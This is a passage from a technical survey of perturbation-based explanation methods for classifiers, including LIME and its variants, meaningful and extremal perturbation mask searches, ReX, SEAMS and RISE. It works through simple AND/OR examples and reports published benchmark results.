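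The text version behaves somewhat differently because it first picks at random how many words to delete, with every number equally likely. In a comment with 20 distinct words, about one sample in 20 lacks just one word, so nearly intact texts noticeably influence the fit.

### What the coefficients converge to

LIME samples at random, so its coefficients vary from run to run. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, for images, the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of samples grows. Their bound on the number of samples needed is very loose, and convergence can be much faster. The bound is proportional to d^7 × exp(4/ν²), where d is the number of superpixels and ν is the kernel width. This factor is about 10^40 for 60 superpixels at the default width. In their tests on a handwritten digit, with a simple detector for a bright shape, five runs with 1,000 samples each gave coefficients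 close to the predicted ones.

When the kernel is very wide, the limit has a simple form:

b_j = 2 (E[v | part j kept] − E[v]),

where E denotes an average over random masks. A fair coin keeps part j half of the time, so the overall average lies midway between the average with the part and the average without it. Doubling the gap gives the full difference between the two, as in the hand calculation: for OR, 2 × (1 − 3/4) = 1/2.

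LIME's coefficients shrink when a shape is spread over many superpixels, since each of p superpixels gets only about 1/2^(p−1). If a classifier needs ten superpixels at once, each one's coefficient is about 0.002, although removing any of them would take the score from 1 to 0. Only about one in 1,000 random masks would keep all ten, so LIME would most likely return noise, while removing superpixels one at a time would find all ten. Dividing the image into smaller superpixels makes this worse.

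If a model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, its LIME coefficients are also the sums of theirs, apart from sampling noise and the slight effect of the ridge penalty. Similarly, a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. This applies only to the quantity that LIME explains. Many classifiers add up evidence and then squeeze the total into a probability between 0 and 1, and explanations of that probability don't add up this way even when explanations of the evidence do.

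For smooth models, Garreau and Mardaoui found a link between LIME and integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from the replacement image to the original and multiplies it by the change in each pixel. They summed integrated gradients over each of LIME's superpixels and compared the two methods' top five, measuring overlap as the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on small images and 0.35 for InceptionV3 on ordinary photographs, where random choice would give about 0.05. Integrated gradients needed 20 steps, compared with LIME's 1,000 queries, but it requires access to the model's gradients. The link also fails for models such as random forests, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

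### Settings that erase or reverse a feature

A linear model is a good test for the table version of LIME because the model's weights show what the explanation should reflect. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses a simplified table version that measures the actual distance between rows instead of counting changed bins. It proves that, for a linear model, each coefficient in the explanation is proportional to the model's gradient in that column, and that columns the model ignores get zero.

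However, the factor of proportionality differs between columns. For the model f(x) = 10x_1 − 10x_2, which ignores eight other columns, a kernel width of 1 gave coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1. These sizes are misleading because the model depends equally strongly on both columns. At a width of 0.53, only the second column's coefficient fell to zero, so the explanation left out an important column because of a setting unrelated to the model.

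This result is often repeated as a flaw of LIME in general, but it does not hold for the default software. In their later analysis of that software, Garreau and von Luxburg found that for a linear model the kernel width drops out of the formula altogether. The coefficient is

b_j = w_j × (average of m* − m_b over the other bins),

where w_j is the model's weight for the column, m* is the mean of the sampled values in the bin that contains this row's value, and m_b is the mean in another bin. Now the number of bins can make a column vanish.

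Suppose a column has values spread evenly from −10 to 10, the model gives it a weight of 3, and the row being explained has the value 1. With four bins, the bin means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the row falls in the third bin. That bin's mean differs from the others by 10, 5 and −5. These differences average 3.33, and multiplying by the weight gives a coefficient of 10. With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The row falls in the middle bin, so the differences cancel and the coefficient is 0.

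Garreau and von Luxburg object that changing the bins should not erase a meaningful feature. But the coefficient of 10 is no more trustworthy than the 0. KernelSHAP would give this column its weight times its distance from the average, which is 3 × (1 − 0) = 3. A value close to the average contributes little to a linear score, and the four-bin explanation exaggerates that contribution. With four bins, the coefficient also flips abruptly, from 10 for a row with the value 0.1 to −10 for a row with −0.1.

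The kernel width matters for nonlinear models, even in the default software. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a nonlinear regression model on wine data, recomputed the coefficients over a range of widths, and found that one feature's coefficient changed sign. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same for the word "came" in a text. Its coefficient was negative at widths near 0.1 and positive above 0.2, a range that includes the default of 0.25. They know of no principled way to choose the width. For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, which make the explanation less local but avoid the range where coefficients shrink towards zero and signs tend to change.

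### Repairs to the sampling and the weights

Knab and colleagues sort 48 variants of LIME by the defects they address. These defects are explanations that are not local enough, surrogates that fit the black box poorly, output that people find hard to interpret, instability, and slowness. Fixing one defect can worsen another, as when drawing more samples makes an explanation more stable but slower to compute.

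There is little evidence for most of these variants. Knab and colleagues found no available code for half of the techniques, and many papers compare a new variant only with standard LIME. The names can also be confusing, since *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) lists two different methods called S-LIME.

One of those two uses a statistical test to decide how many samples an explanation needs to be stable. DLIME instead removes the randomness by grouping the training data into clusters and fitting the surrogate to rows from the cluster nearest to the input, so repeated runs give the same explanation. This requires training data, and the explanation can still be wrong. BayLIME combines the samples with prior knowledge about which parts of the input matter, which steadies the coefficients but can bias them if that knowledge is wrong. OptiLIME searches systematically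 for a kernel width that balances stability against fit. Readers still need to know which width it picked, because the width determines how large a region around the input the explanation describes.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) attributes LIME's instability to tiny sample weights. It uses the LIME paper's kernel with a distance that grows with the number of missing parts. At a width of 0.25, a sample with a single part removed has a weight of exp(−16), about one ten-millionth. Almost all samples therefore have negligible influence on the fit, and the ridge penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero. The argument is correct for that distance, but it does not apply to the image software's default, where a sample with half its superpixels missing still has a weight of 0.50.

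Tan and colleagues' remedy is useful when weights get small. It draws masks in proportion to their weights and then counts them equally in the fit, so it doesn't query the classifier on samples that would barely affect the result. With their kernel, each part of the input is kept with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), where σ is the kernel width. At σ = 1 this probability is 0.73, compared with 0.5 in LIME. The coefficients approach the same limit as LIME's, and Tan and colleagues prove that they can get close to it with far fewer samples.

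Tan and colleagues also object that weighting distant samples does not make them local. On photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, the distance between LIME's altered images and the original was about 0.7 times the length of the original, with each image treated as a list of pixel values. Blacking out half of an evenly bright image would give the same figure. They propose making small random changes to the input instead, which also removes the need for a replacement colour. In their tests on images, this improved both stability and the fit near the input. As the changes get smaller, however, the method approaches the gradient, which fails where the score has levelled off. It also no longer measures the effect of removing a part of the input.

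### Repairs to the surrogate

Better sampling cannot make a linear surrogate reproduce AND or OR, because no choice of two coefficients and a constant matches all four scores. A decision tree that splits on A and then on B matches them exactly, so several variants of LIME replace the linear formula.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit an ordinary decision tree to the samples and convert it into a small neural network by replacing each yes-or-no split with a gradual transition. They then adjust all the splits together to match the black box. They compare this surrogate with a linear one and an ordinary tree on eight datasets, with a neural network as the black box. They measure fit by R-squared on altered inputs, and stability by the average similarity between explanations of the same input from repeated runs, where 1 means that all the explanations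 point in the same direction.

| Dataset | Fit: linear | Fit: tree | Fit: neural tree | Stability: linear | Stability: neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Covertype | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
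| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree fits best on seven of the eight datasets, with a very large gain on California Housing. The exception is Ames Housing, where the linear surrogate fits clearly better. On six of the eight datasets, the linear surrogate accounts for about half of the local variation or less, so its coefficients leave out much of what the black box does near the prediction being explained.

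The neural tree is less stable than the linear surrogate on every dataset, most of all on Digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation between runs raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help only someone who runs the method many times and can tell which result is best. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also checked whether neighbouring data points get similar explanations. On this measure, the neural tree did best on four datasets and worse than the linear surrogate on the other four.

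*Beyond Linear Surrogates* keeps the default width but samples from a ball around the input and fits a surrogate made of straight pieces joined at bends. On two datasets, Diabetes and Wine, and three types of classifier, its error was lower and less variable than LIME's. A flexible surrogate should fit better, so the harder test is whether a person can still read it. If the software reduces a tree to one importance value per column, the difference between AND and OR can disappear again. Anchors, a later method by LIME's creators, avoids this by presenting a rule instead of coefficients. One such rule is that the words "not bad" together indicate a positive review.

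### Regional explanations

Some models follow different rules in different regions, and an explanation of one input can pick up a rule that does not apply to it. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, give the example

f(x) = a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2 if x_6 ≤ 0, and a_3 x_3 + a_4 x_4 if x_6 > 0.

For an input with x_6 = −2, only the first formula applies, so changing x_3 has no effect. But LIME redraws every feature, including x_6. If half of the redrawn x_6 values are positive, half of the samples follow the other formula, and with a wide kernel x_3 gets half the coefficient it would have if that formula applied everywhere. Amoukou and Brunel consider any credit to x_3 an error and show that Shapley values have the same problem.

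Whether the credit given to x_3 is an error depends on the question. Column x_3 would matter if x_6 were different, just as either part of an OR matters once the other is missing. But the credit is misleading to someone who wants to know what this score depends on while x_6 stays as it is. A narrower kernel would reduce the credit.

Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO, trains one model on all the columns and further models that each leave out one column. For every row, it records how much the prediction error increases without each column. It then groups rows with similar increases and gives each row its group's average increase for each column, which avoids the noise of explaining one row at a time. In the example, rows with negative x_6 would tend to be grouped separately from rows with positive x_6.

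R-LOCO requires the true outcomes as well as the inputs, and it involves training new models. A model trained without a column can compensate by using a related column, which a fixed black box cannot do. R-LOCO therefore measures how much a column helps predict the outcome in one region of the data, which can differ from how much a given black box relies on that column.

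## Searching for the smallest decisive region (meaningful perturbation)

LIME scores every part of the input but leaves the reader to decide how many of the top-scoring parts it took to produce the prediction. Fong and Vedaldi's meaningful perturbation method looks for those parts directly. It searches for either a small region whose removal destroys the prediction or a small region that is enough to keep it.

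### Explanations as rules

Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a black box responds to certain inputs. For a classifier that detects robins, one rule is that the output is "robin" exactly when the photograph shows a robin. Another is that rotating a photograph leaves the output unchanged. Such rules can be wrong, but their error is measurable. To test the rotation rule, one can rotate many photographs, run the classifier on both versions of each, and count how often the outputs differ.

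A useful rule must be informative as well as accurate. A rule that the output stays the same under a rotation of zero degrees is always true, but it explains nothing. A rule that covers all rotations up to 30 degrees is more informative than one that stops at 10, so Fong and Vedaldi prefer the largest angle at which the rule still holds well. They look for small regions for the same reason. Blurring an entire photograph will nearly always destroy the prediction, so a rule about the whole image is accurate but uninformative, while a rule about one small region is much more specific.

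A region is also a narrower explanation than LIME's surrogate, which predicts a score for every mask. The region supports a prediction for only one mask, but that prediction is easy to check by blurring the region and running the classifier once.

### Deletion and preservation

As before, v(m) is the score after applying the mask m, but each value m_i can now lie anywhere between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep). The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse:

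minimise λ Σ (1 − m_i) + v(m).

The preservation game looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high:

minimise λ Σ m_i − v(m).

The sums measure how much of the input the mask removes or keeps, and λ is the price of each unit. For the AND and OR classifiers with parts A and B, a price of 0.1 gives these totals, where the lowest number in each column wins:

| Parts kept | Deletion, AND | Deletion, OR | Preservation, AND | Preservation, OR |
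|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 1.0 | **−0.8** | −0.8 |
| A only | **0.1** | 1.1 | 0.1 | **−0.9** |
| B only | **0.1** | 1.1 | 0.1 | **−0.9** |
| neither | 0.2 | **0.2** | 0 | 0 |

Deletion removes one part for AND and both parts for OR. Preservation keeps both parts for AND and one for OR, so either game distinguishes AND from OR. Both games also distinguish OR from a classifier that ignores its input, which occlusion could not do. For a classifier that always returns 1, deletion removes nothing and preservation keeps nothing.

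The table also shows that a single region can leave out relevant parts of the input. AND needs both A and B, but the deletion game selects only one of them, and the choice is arbitrary. The preservation game has the same problem with OR. The result also depends on λ. If λ is above 0.5, the penalty for removing both parts of the OR input is larger than the resulting drop in the score, so the deletion game selects neither part.

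Photographs with several similar objects behave like OR. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) used a mask search to find both regions in a photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region showed only part of one seal's face, with whiskers, yet the classifier was over 90% confident in "seal". The smallest destroying region was much larger because it had to remove the evidence from all the seals.

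### Why the plain search finds artifacts

The mask for a 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 values, too many to try every combination, so Fong and Vedaldi use gradient descent. They compute how the objective would change with each mask value, move every value slightly in the direction that improves the objective, and repeat.

With this much freedom, the search can lower the score without removing anything a person would call evidence. It drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup in one photograph, and in another, of a pole against the sky, it left the pole unchanged and added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky. The network no longer recognised either image. Dabkowski and Gal show an even subtler mask that barely changes a photograph of a tabby cat but completely destroys the prediction.

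These masks exploit a known weakness of neural networks. Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect when each is chosen to push the score in the same direction. The size penalty doesn't prevent this, because lowering every mask value from 1 to 0.98 adds the same penalty as deleting 2% of the image. The resulting rule is true, since the mask does make the score collapse, but it describes how the network responds to an artificial pattern, and Fong and Vedaldi wanted to know how it behaves on ordinary photographs.

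They restrict the search in three ways:

- **A coarse mask.** The search adjusts only 28 × 28 = 784 values, then enlarges the mask eightfold and smooths it. A mask made this way cannot contain fine patterns.
- **A penalty on total variation**, which measures how much neighbouring mask values differ. Fong and Vedaldi raise each difference to the third power, so a sudden jump from 0 to 1 costs 1, while four steps of 1/4 cost only 4 × (1/4)³ = 1/16. The search therefore prefers a few compact regions with soft edges.
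- **Jitter.** At each step, the image shifts by a few random pixels relative to the mask. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with particular pixels stops working.

Replacing parts of the image with a constant colour or noise makes artifacts easier to produce, because a mask can create sharp contrasts with either fill. Blur is safer and is the default.

### The full method

With these restrictions, the deletion game becomes

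minimise λ_1 Σ (1 − m_i) + λ_2 Σ |∇m_i|^β + average over shifts τ of f(Φ(x_τ, M)).

Here ∇m_i is the difference between a mask value and its neighbours, x_τ is the shifted image, and M is the enlarged and smoothed mask. Fong and Vedaldi used these settings for GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Price of removal, λ_1 | 0.0001 |
| Price of variation, λ_2 | 0.01 |
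| Exponent, β | 3 |
| Coarse mask | 28 × 28, enlarged 8 times |
| Smoothing of the enlarged mask | Gaussian, spread of 5 pixels |
| Maximum blur of the image | Gaussian, spread of 10 pixels |
| Shift | 0 to 3 pixels |
| Search | 300 steps of Adam (a standard form of gradient descent), learning rate 0.1 |

The search starts with a blurred circle in the middle of the image, the smallest that produces 99% of the score drop from blurring the whole image. This starting point matters for a classifier that computes the OR of two parts, A and B. If partial masks give it the score 1 − (1 − m_A)(1 − m_B), the slope is zero when both parts are fully present. A search that began with the untouched input would have no slope to follow, even though removing both parts lowers the score. When the search starts with the evidence already removed, it only has to determine how much can be restored.

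In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested the method on 1,735 photographs and found that changing the blur radius or number of steps could visibly change the map for the same prediction. A larger radius made the maps more scattered. The maps were much more stable for classifiers trained to resist small changes to pixels, which suggests that part of the instability comes from the network being explained.

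### What the 2017 experiments found

The method is meant to find small regions that matter, so Fong and Vedaldi tested how small its regions were. They drew the tightest box around the highlighted area in their own maps and in those of rival methods, and blurred everything inside it. They looked for the smallest box that suppressed the score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. Their method gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels. This is a fair check that the search works, but it favours their method because the rival methods were not designed to minimise a blurred area.

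To test for artifacts, they smoothed the masks further, turned them into plain black-and-white shapes, and applied them to 5,000 photographs using blur, constant colour and noise as replacements. With all three, the score fell quickly as the shapes grew. A delicate pattern would probably not have survived that treatment, so the result is good evidence that the masks don't depend on one. It is weaker evidence that the masks mark the right place, because the test didn't compare them with equally large shapes elsewhere in the image, and grey patches can lower a score wherever they fall.

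A photograph of a truck shows what direct testing can add. Contrastive excitation backprop, a method that traces a class score back through a network's layers, highlighted the truck's rear bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the score for the truck from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring the region that the mask search had chosen, in the upper half of the truck, lowered it sharply. (A similar check on a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce" pointed to a spoon.)

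Researchers can also use the masks to test a general hypothesis about a classifier. Fong and Vedaldi had noticed that the masks tended to remove animals' faces and leave their feet. They took 3,558 photographs from 76 animal classes in which people had marked eyes and feet, and averaged the mask values in a small window around each mark. In all 76 classes, the masks removed more around the eyes. For tigers, the average mask value was 3.82 times as high at the feet as at the eyes, but for bison it was only 1.07 times as high. Position may explain part of this result, because feet are often near the edge of a photograph and the search starts in the centre.

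The last application was to adversarial examples, which are images with faint noise added that is computed to cause a wrong prediction. The masks for these images looked abnormal, and a second network could tell from the mask alone whether an image was clean or adversarial 93.6% of the time. Applying the masks to 5,000 adversarial images also restored the classifier's original label for 40.6% of them. However, blurring any region removes its fine noise, so some of that recovery may have little to do with which region was chosen.

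### Poor localisation, and when it matters

The method did less well on tests that compare its maps with objects that people had marked. In one test, a box drawn from each map counts as an error unless the box and the marked object share more than half of their combined area. On about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the method's error rate was 43.1% to 44.0%, depending on how Fong and Vedaldi turned maps into boxes. The best rival had an error rate of 38.7%, and even the plain gradient did better, at 41.7%. According to Dabkowski and Gal, placing a box in the middle of every image gives an error rate of 46.3%, only slightly worse than the method's.

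The pointing game counts a map as successful if its strongest point lies on the object. On about 20,000 photographs of cluttered everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, meaningful perturbation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for ordinary occlusion and 51.0% for contrastive excitation backprop, which had been wrong about the truck's bumper.

These tests measure agreement with people about where the object is, while the deletion game searches for the smallest area the classifier depends on. In a photograph of a Pekingese, the mask covered only the face. If the face fills a quarter of the box around the dog, a box drawn exactly around the face has an overlap of 0.25 and counts as an error. A classifier may also depend on something next to the object, in which case a faithful map should highlight that instead of the object.

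But this defence doesn't cover every failure. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method often produced no clear region when the object was very small, a fault of the search, because its penalties on size and variation favour masks suited to large, easily visible objects. A low localisation score could reflect either cause, and telling them apart requires a direct test on the classifier.

### Searching without gradients

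Fong and Vedaldi call their method model-agnostic, but it uses gradient descent, which needs the slope of the score at every step. Someone who can only send in images and read scores can't get the slope directly, but could estimate it by slightly changing each mask value in turn. With 784 values, that takes 785 queries per step, or about 235,000 for 300 steps.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed a search for small sufficient sets that uses only queries. The investigator sets a threshold for the score, and the procedure then works backwards from the full input:

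1. Try masking each remaining part, and permanently mask the one whose removal leaves the highest score. Continue until nothing is left, recording the order.
2. Restore the parts in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. The restored parts form one sufficient input subset.
3. Mask that subset, and repeat the search on the other parts until they can no longer reach the threshold on their own.

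Step 1 continues even after the score drops below the threshold, because masking more parts may raise it again. Masking any single part of the resulting subset takes the score below the threshold, but a different, smaller subset may also meet the threshold, because the procedure never reconsiders a removal.

The preservation game finds only one region even when several are sufficient, and repeating the search solves this problem. For OR, the repeated search returns two subsets, A and B, while for AND it returns one subset containing both. In a beer review that a model rated positively for aroma, it found three separate groups of words, each enough for the rating by itself.

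The drawback is that ranking d parts takes d(d+1)/2 queries, which is 19,306 for the 196 patches used earlier and about 1.26 billion if the parts are the individual pixels of a 224-by-224 image. So for large images, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, went back to using gradients to choose which pixels to mask.

Carter and colleagues' main finding was that a sufficient set of pixels need not show anything people can recognize. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, they kept only the 5% of pixels that survived removal longest. The networks classified these scattered dots as accurately as the full photographs and with slightly more confidence, although people could not tell what the dots showed. New classifiers trained only on such dots did nearly as well as classifiers trained on full images. Carter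 and colleagues concluded that the dots carry real statistical patterns in the dataset.

Another possible reading is that the pattern of remaining pixels itself reveals the class, since the procedure chose them to support that class, and a new classifier could learn to use that pattern. One network classified its own dots with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design reached only 25.8% on them. On either reading, a region can be sufficient for a network without containing anything a person would recognise, especially if the search can pick single pixels.

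ReX, which Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, saves queries by starting with large parts of the image. It cuts the image into four, tests the combinations of covered and uncovered parts, and subdivides only the parts in combinations that the classifier still assigns to the original class. Each part gets a degree of responsibility. As *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains, a part that suffices alone has responsibility 1, and a part in a smallest sufficient set of five has 1/5. If the classifier computed the OR of two parts, each would get 1, and if it computed their AND, each would get 1/2. By default, ReX repeats this process from 20 random divisions, then ranks the pixels by responsibility and restores them in that order until the original class comes back.

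Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran ReX on 15 classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average sufficient set covered about 5% of the image for the networks with the smallest sets, including the billion-parameter EVA Giant, and 23% to 25% for the older Inception networks. Different networks also used different pixels. The overlap between the sets for the best networks of each design was 0.14 to 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets.

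Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. But they acknowledge that, because ReX replaces the rest of the image with a constant, a small set may equally show that a network handles blanked-out images well. A difference in set size between two networks is therefore weak evidence of which one normally uses more of the image.

### Training a network to draw the mask

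Hundreds of steps per image are too slow for video or large collections. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to produce the mask in a single pass. Its training objective combines both games:

λ_1 TV(m) + λ_2 (average of m) − log v(m) + λ_3 v(1 − m)^λ_4.

TV(m) is the total variation, and the average of m is the share of the image that the mask keeps. The third term penalises a region that isn't sufficient on its own for a high score. The fourth uses the inverted mask, 1 − m, to penalise a region whose removal leaves the score high. Its exponent of 0.3 stops the penalty from becoming negligible when that score is already low, since 0.01^0.3 is still about 0.25.

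If the penalty on area is small, this objective selects both parts for AND and for OR. For AND, one part alone is not sufficient, and for OR, a part left outside the mask would keep the score at 1. The combined region is more complete than the result of either game, but it no longer shows whether both parts are required or either one is enough.

Dabkowski and Gal trained one mask generator for each classifier, on 250,000 photographs. The generator takes an image and the class to explain. At first it masked the most prominent object whatever the class, so in 30% of training examples they supplied a wrong class, for which the best mask was empty. They varied the replacement at random, using blur half of the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that the generator couldn't adapt to one of them.

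The trained generator produced over 100 masks per second. Its localisation error for GoogLeNet was 36.9%, against 43.1% for the search by Fong and Vedaldi, and its masks followed the outlines of objects closely. However, the generator does not query the classifier after training, and it is built on a network that had already learned to recognise ImageNet objects. A sharp outline may therefore reflect what the generator learned about objects rather than what the classifier used. Dabkowski and Gal accept that their generator may have biases of its own. Two queries per image, one with the region kept and one with it removed, are enough to test whether the mask has the intended effect on the classifier.

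### Fixing the area

Choosing the weight λ remained a problem for the search. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) point out in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that score, area and smoothness have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to tell which is better.

The extremal perturbation method fixes the mask's area. For a given share a of the image, such as 10%, it searches for the smooth mask of exactly that size that keeps the score highest. Repeating the search for several sizes gives a curve of score against area. The extremal perturbation is the smallest mask that reaches a chosen target, usually the score of the untouched image. The curve reaches 1 at half the input for OR, but only at the whole input for AND.

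Gradient descent can't easily keep the mask's area fixed, so the method sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with an ideal list. For 10% of 1,000 pixels, this list has 900 zeros followed by 100 ones. The penalty is the squared difference between the two lists, weighted so heavily that the mask has to match. This also pushes the values towards 0 or 1. To keep the mask smooth, Fong and colleagues build it from small overlapping discs with soft edges. Each pixel takes the highest value that any disc gives it, because averaging would leave most of the mask between 0 and 1.

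An extremal mask supports a stronger rule than a deletion mask, namely that no smaller smooth region reaches the target. The rule can be wrong, because the search can miss a better region, and it still depends on blur as the replacement. On the curve for one photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. In 98.45% of ImageNet validation photographs, enlarging the area up to the size of the extremal mask never lowered the score, which suggests that the network (VGG16, from 2014) mostly adds up evidence as more of the image becomes visible.

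In the pointing game on COCO, the new masks succeeded 56.5% of the time with ResNet-50, close to the 58.5% of the best competing method. Fong and colleagues found that the 2017 method was not competitive on the same benchmark. But each new mask took 1,600 steps, and a curve needs several masks.

### Mask searches since 2025

Recent methods mostly still optimise a mask, but change what it may look like or what it has to preserve. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) allows only a single smooth outline around a movable centre. A few numbers describe the whole outline, so the mask cannot contain scattered artifacts. The paper compares this method with the smooth masks of 2019 on two sets of 100 photographs, measuring the share of the highlighted area that fell on the marked object.

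| Network and photographs | Smooth masks (2019) | Single outline (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.806 | 0.779 |
| ResNet-50, COCO | 0.514 | 0.602 |
| DINO, ImageNet | 0.758 | 0.814 |
| DINO, COCO | 0.538 | 0.652 |

DINO is a vision transformer trained without labels. The single outline did better in three of the four comparisons, but compact shapes on objects score well on this measure, and the outline produces such shapes by design. In a faithfulness test on the ImageNet photographs, the older masks did better for ResNet-50 (0.091 against 0.050) and the outline did better for DINO (0.045 against −0.052), though all the values were close to zero. Karimzadeh and colleagues also found that the outline fits elongated objects badly, even when they allow several outlines.

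*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) applies the combined objective to text as well as photographs, using a mask that tends to select groups of words instead of isolated ones. In *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) train a small network to produce masks that preserve both the classifier's prediction and its internal activations, so their method needs access to the classifier's internals.

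*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a preservation game with a more demanding replacement. SEAMS fills the removed area with a blurred copy of the image mixed with a heavily distorted copy that has been rotated, recoloured and partly cut out. This mixture changes at every step, and the mask must still keep the score close to its original value.

Trędowicz and colleagues then kept only the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and filled in the rest from the surrounding pixels. On ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, the average score for the class was 74.2% with SEAMS, 42.8% with iGOS++ (a mask search from 2021) and 23.7% with the extremal perturbations of 2019. The best method without a mask search, DAVE, reached 56.4%. This is a large improvement, and the test replaced pixels differently from the search. But keeping only the top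 10% favors a method built to find small sufficient regions, and the result also depends on how a mask ranks the pixels outside its main region. Cutting the search from 500 steps to 50 raised the score from 73.1% to 79.6% on a sample of 100 images, because a longer search leaves fewer pixels with a useful rank. The shorter search took about 5 seconds per image instead of 49.

SEAMS is also described as model-agnostic, but it too needs gradients. In photographs with several objects of the same kind, it tends to keep only one or a few, as the preservation game does for OR. Its masks were fairly consistent across random seeds, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but masks for a vision transformer and a convolutional network correlated at only 0.27 to 0.33. Kelly and colleagues also found low overlaps using ReX, so it is unsafe to assume that a region that is decisive for one classifier is decisive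 for another, even when both give the same label.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) uses a mask generator to hide part of the image before classification, rather than looking for a mask afterwards. The visible region must be sufficient for the prediction, because the classifier receives nothing else. But the hidden regions might also have contributed to a correct prediction, and the visible region is often larger than the one other methods highlight. The guarantee of sufficiency applies only to systems built this way, so the method cannot explain an existing black box.

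## Averaging over many random removals (RISE and Shapley values)

Most mask searches need gradients, and they usually return one region even when several would suffice. Averaging the classifier's scores over many random masks requires only queries to the classifier, and it assigns importance to every part of the input whose presence tends to raise the score.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, rate each pixel by the average score of the random masks that keep it. If N masks each keep a part with probability p, the attribution of part i is

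R_i = (1 / pN) Σ v(z) z_i,

where the sum runs over the sampled masks. The factor z_i drops the masks that remove part i. Dividing by pN, roughly the number of masks that keep it, turns the sum into an average.

Switching pixels on and off independently would allow far too many masks, and the fine patterns in a mask can themselves change the score. RISE therefore fills a 7 × 7 grid at random, keeping each cell with probability 1/2. It enlarges the grid to 256 × 256 pixels with soft edges and crops a 224 × 224 piece at a random position, so the cell boundaries fall in different places each time. The method needs no superpixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used it to find out why ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep.

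Adding an irrelevant part C to the AND and OR classifiers shows what the numbers mean. OR scores 1 whenever A is present, so A gets 1, and so does B. When C is present, OR scores 1 unless A and B are both missing, which happens a quarter of the time, so C gets 0.75. For AND, A and B get 0.5 each and C gets 0.25.

C affects neither classifier, but its attribution is not zero because RISE gives any part that makes no difference the average score over all masks. Only differences between parts are meaningful, so we can subtract this average from every attribution, which leaves C with zero and A with 0.25 for both classifiers. A's 0.25 is half of its LIME coefficient with a very wide kernel, so the two methods measure the same thing if they use the same parts.

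Subtracting the average score before computing the sum also removes some noise. Suppose a classifier always returns 1. Every attribution should be 1, but the formula divides by the same pN for every part, even though the number of masks that keep each part varies by chance. With 4,000 simple on-off masks, the attributions would have a standard deviation of about 0.016. Stretching the map to the full colour range would make this noise look like a pattern. Subtracting the average would make every attribution zero.

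Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They tested the maps by removing pixels in order of importance, starting with the most important, and averaging the classifier's score as they did so. A lower average is better. On ResNet-50, RISE averaged 0.108, LIME 0.122 and occlusion 0.142. RISE also did best when they restored pixels to a blurred image in the same order. But LIME had only 1,000 queries per image, and the occlusion window had 441 positions, so RISE's larger number of queries may explain part of its advantage. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computation and that some maps are noisy, especially when objects vary in size.

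*GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, measured this noise by comparing maps from independent sets of masks. The correlation between maps rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. Both figures fit the usual rule that the variance of sampling noise is inversely proportional to the number of samples. By that rule, 4,000 masks would give a correlation of about 0.9. The test covered just nine cases, but it shows why RISE is a poor choice when only a few hundred queries are available.

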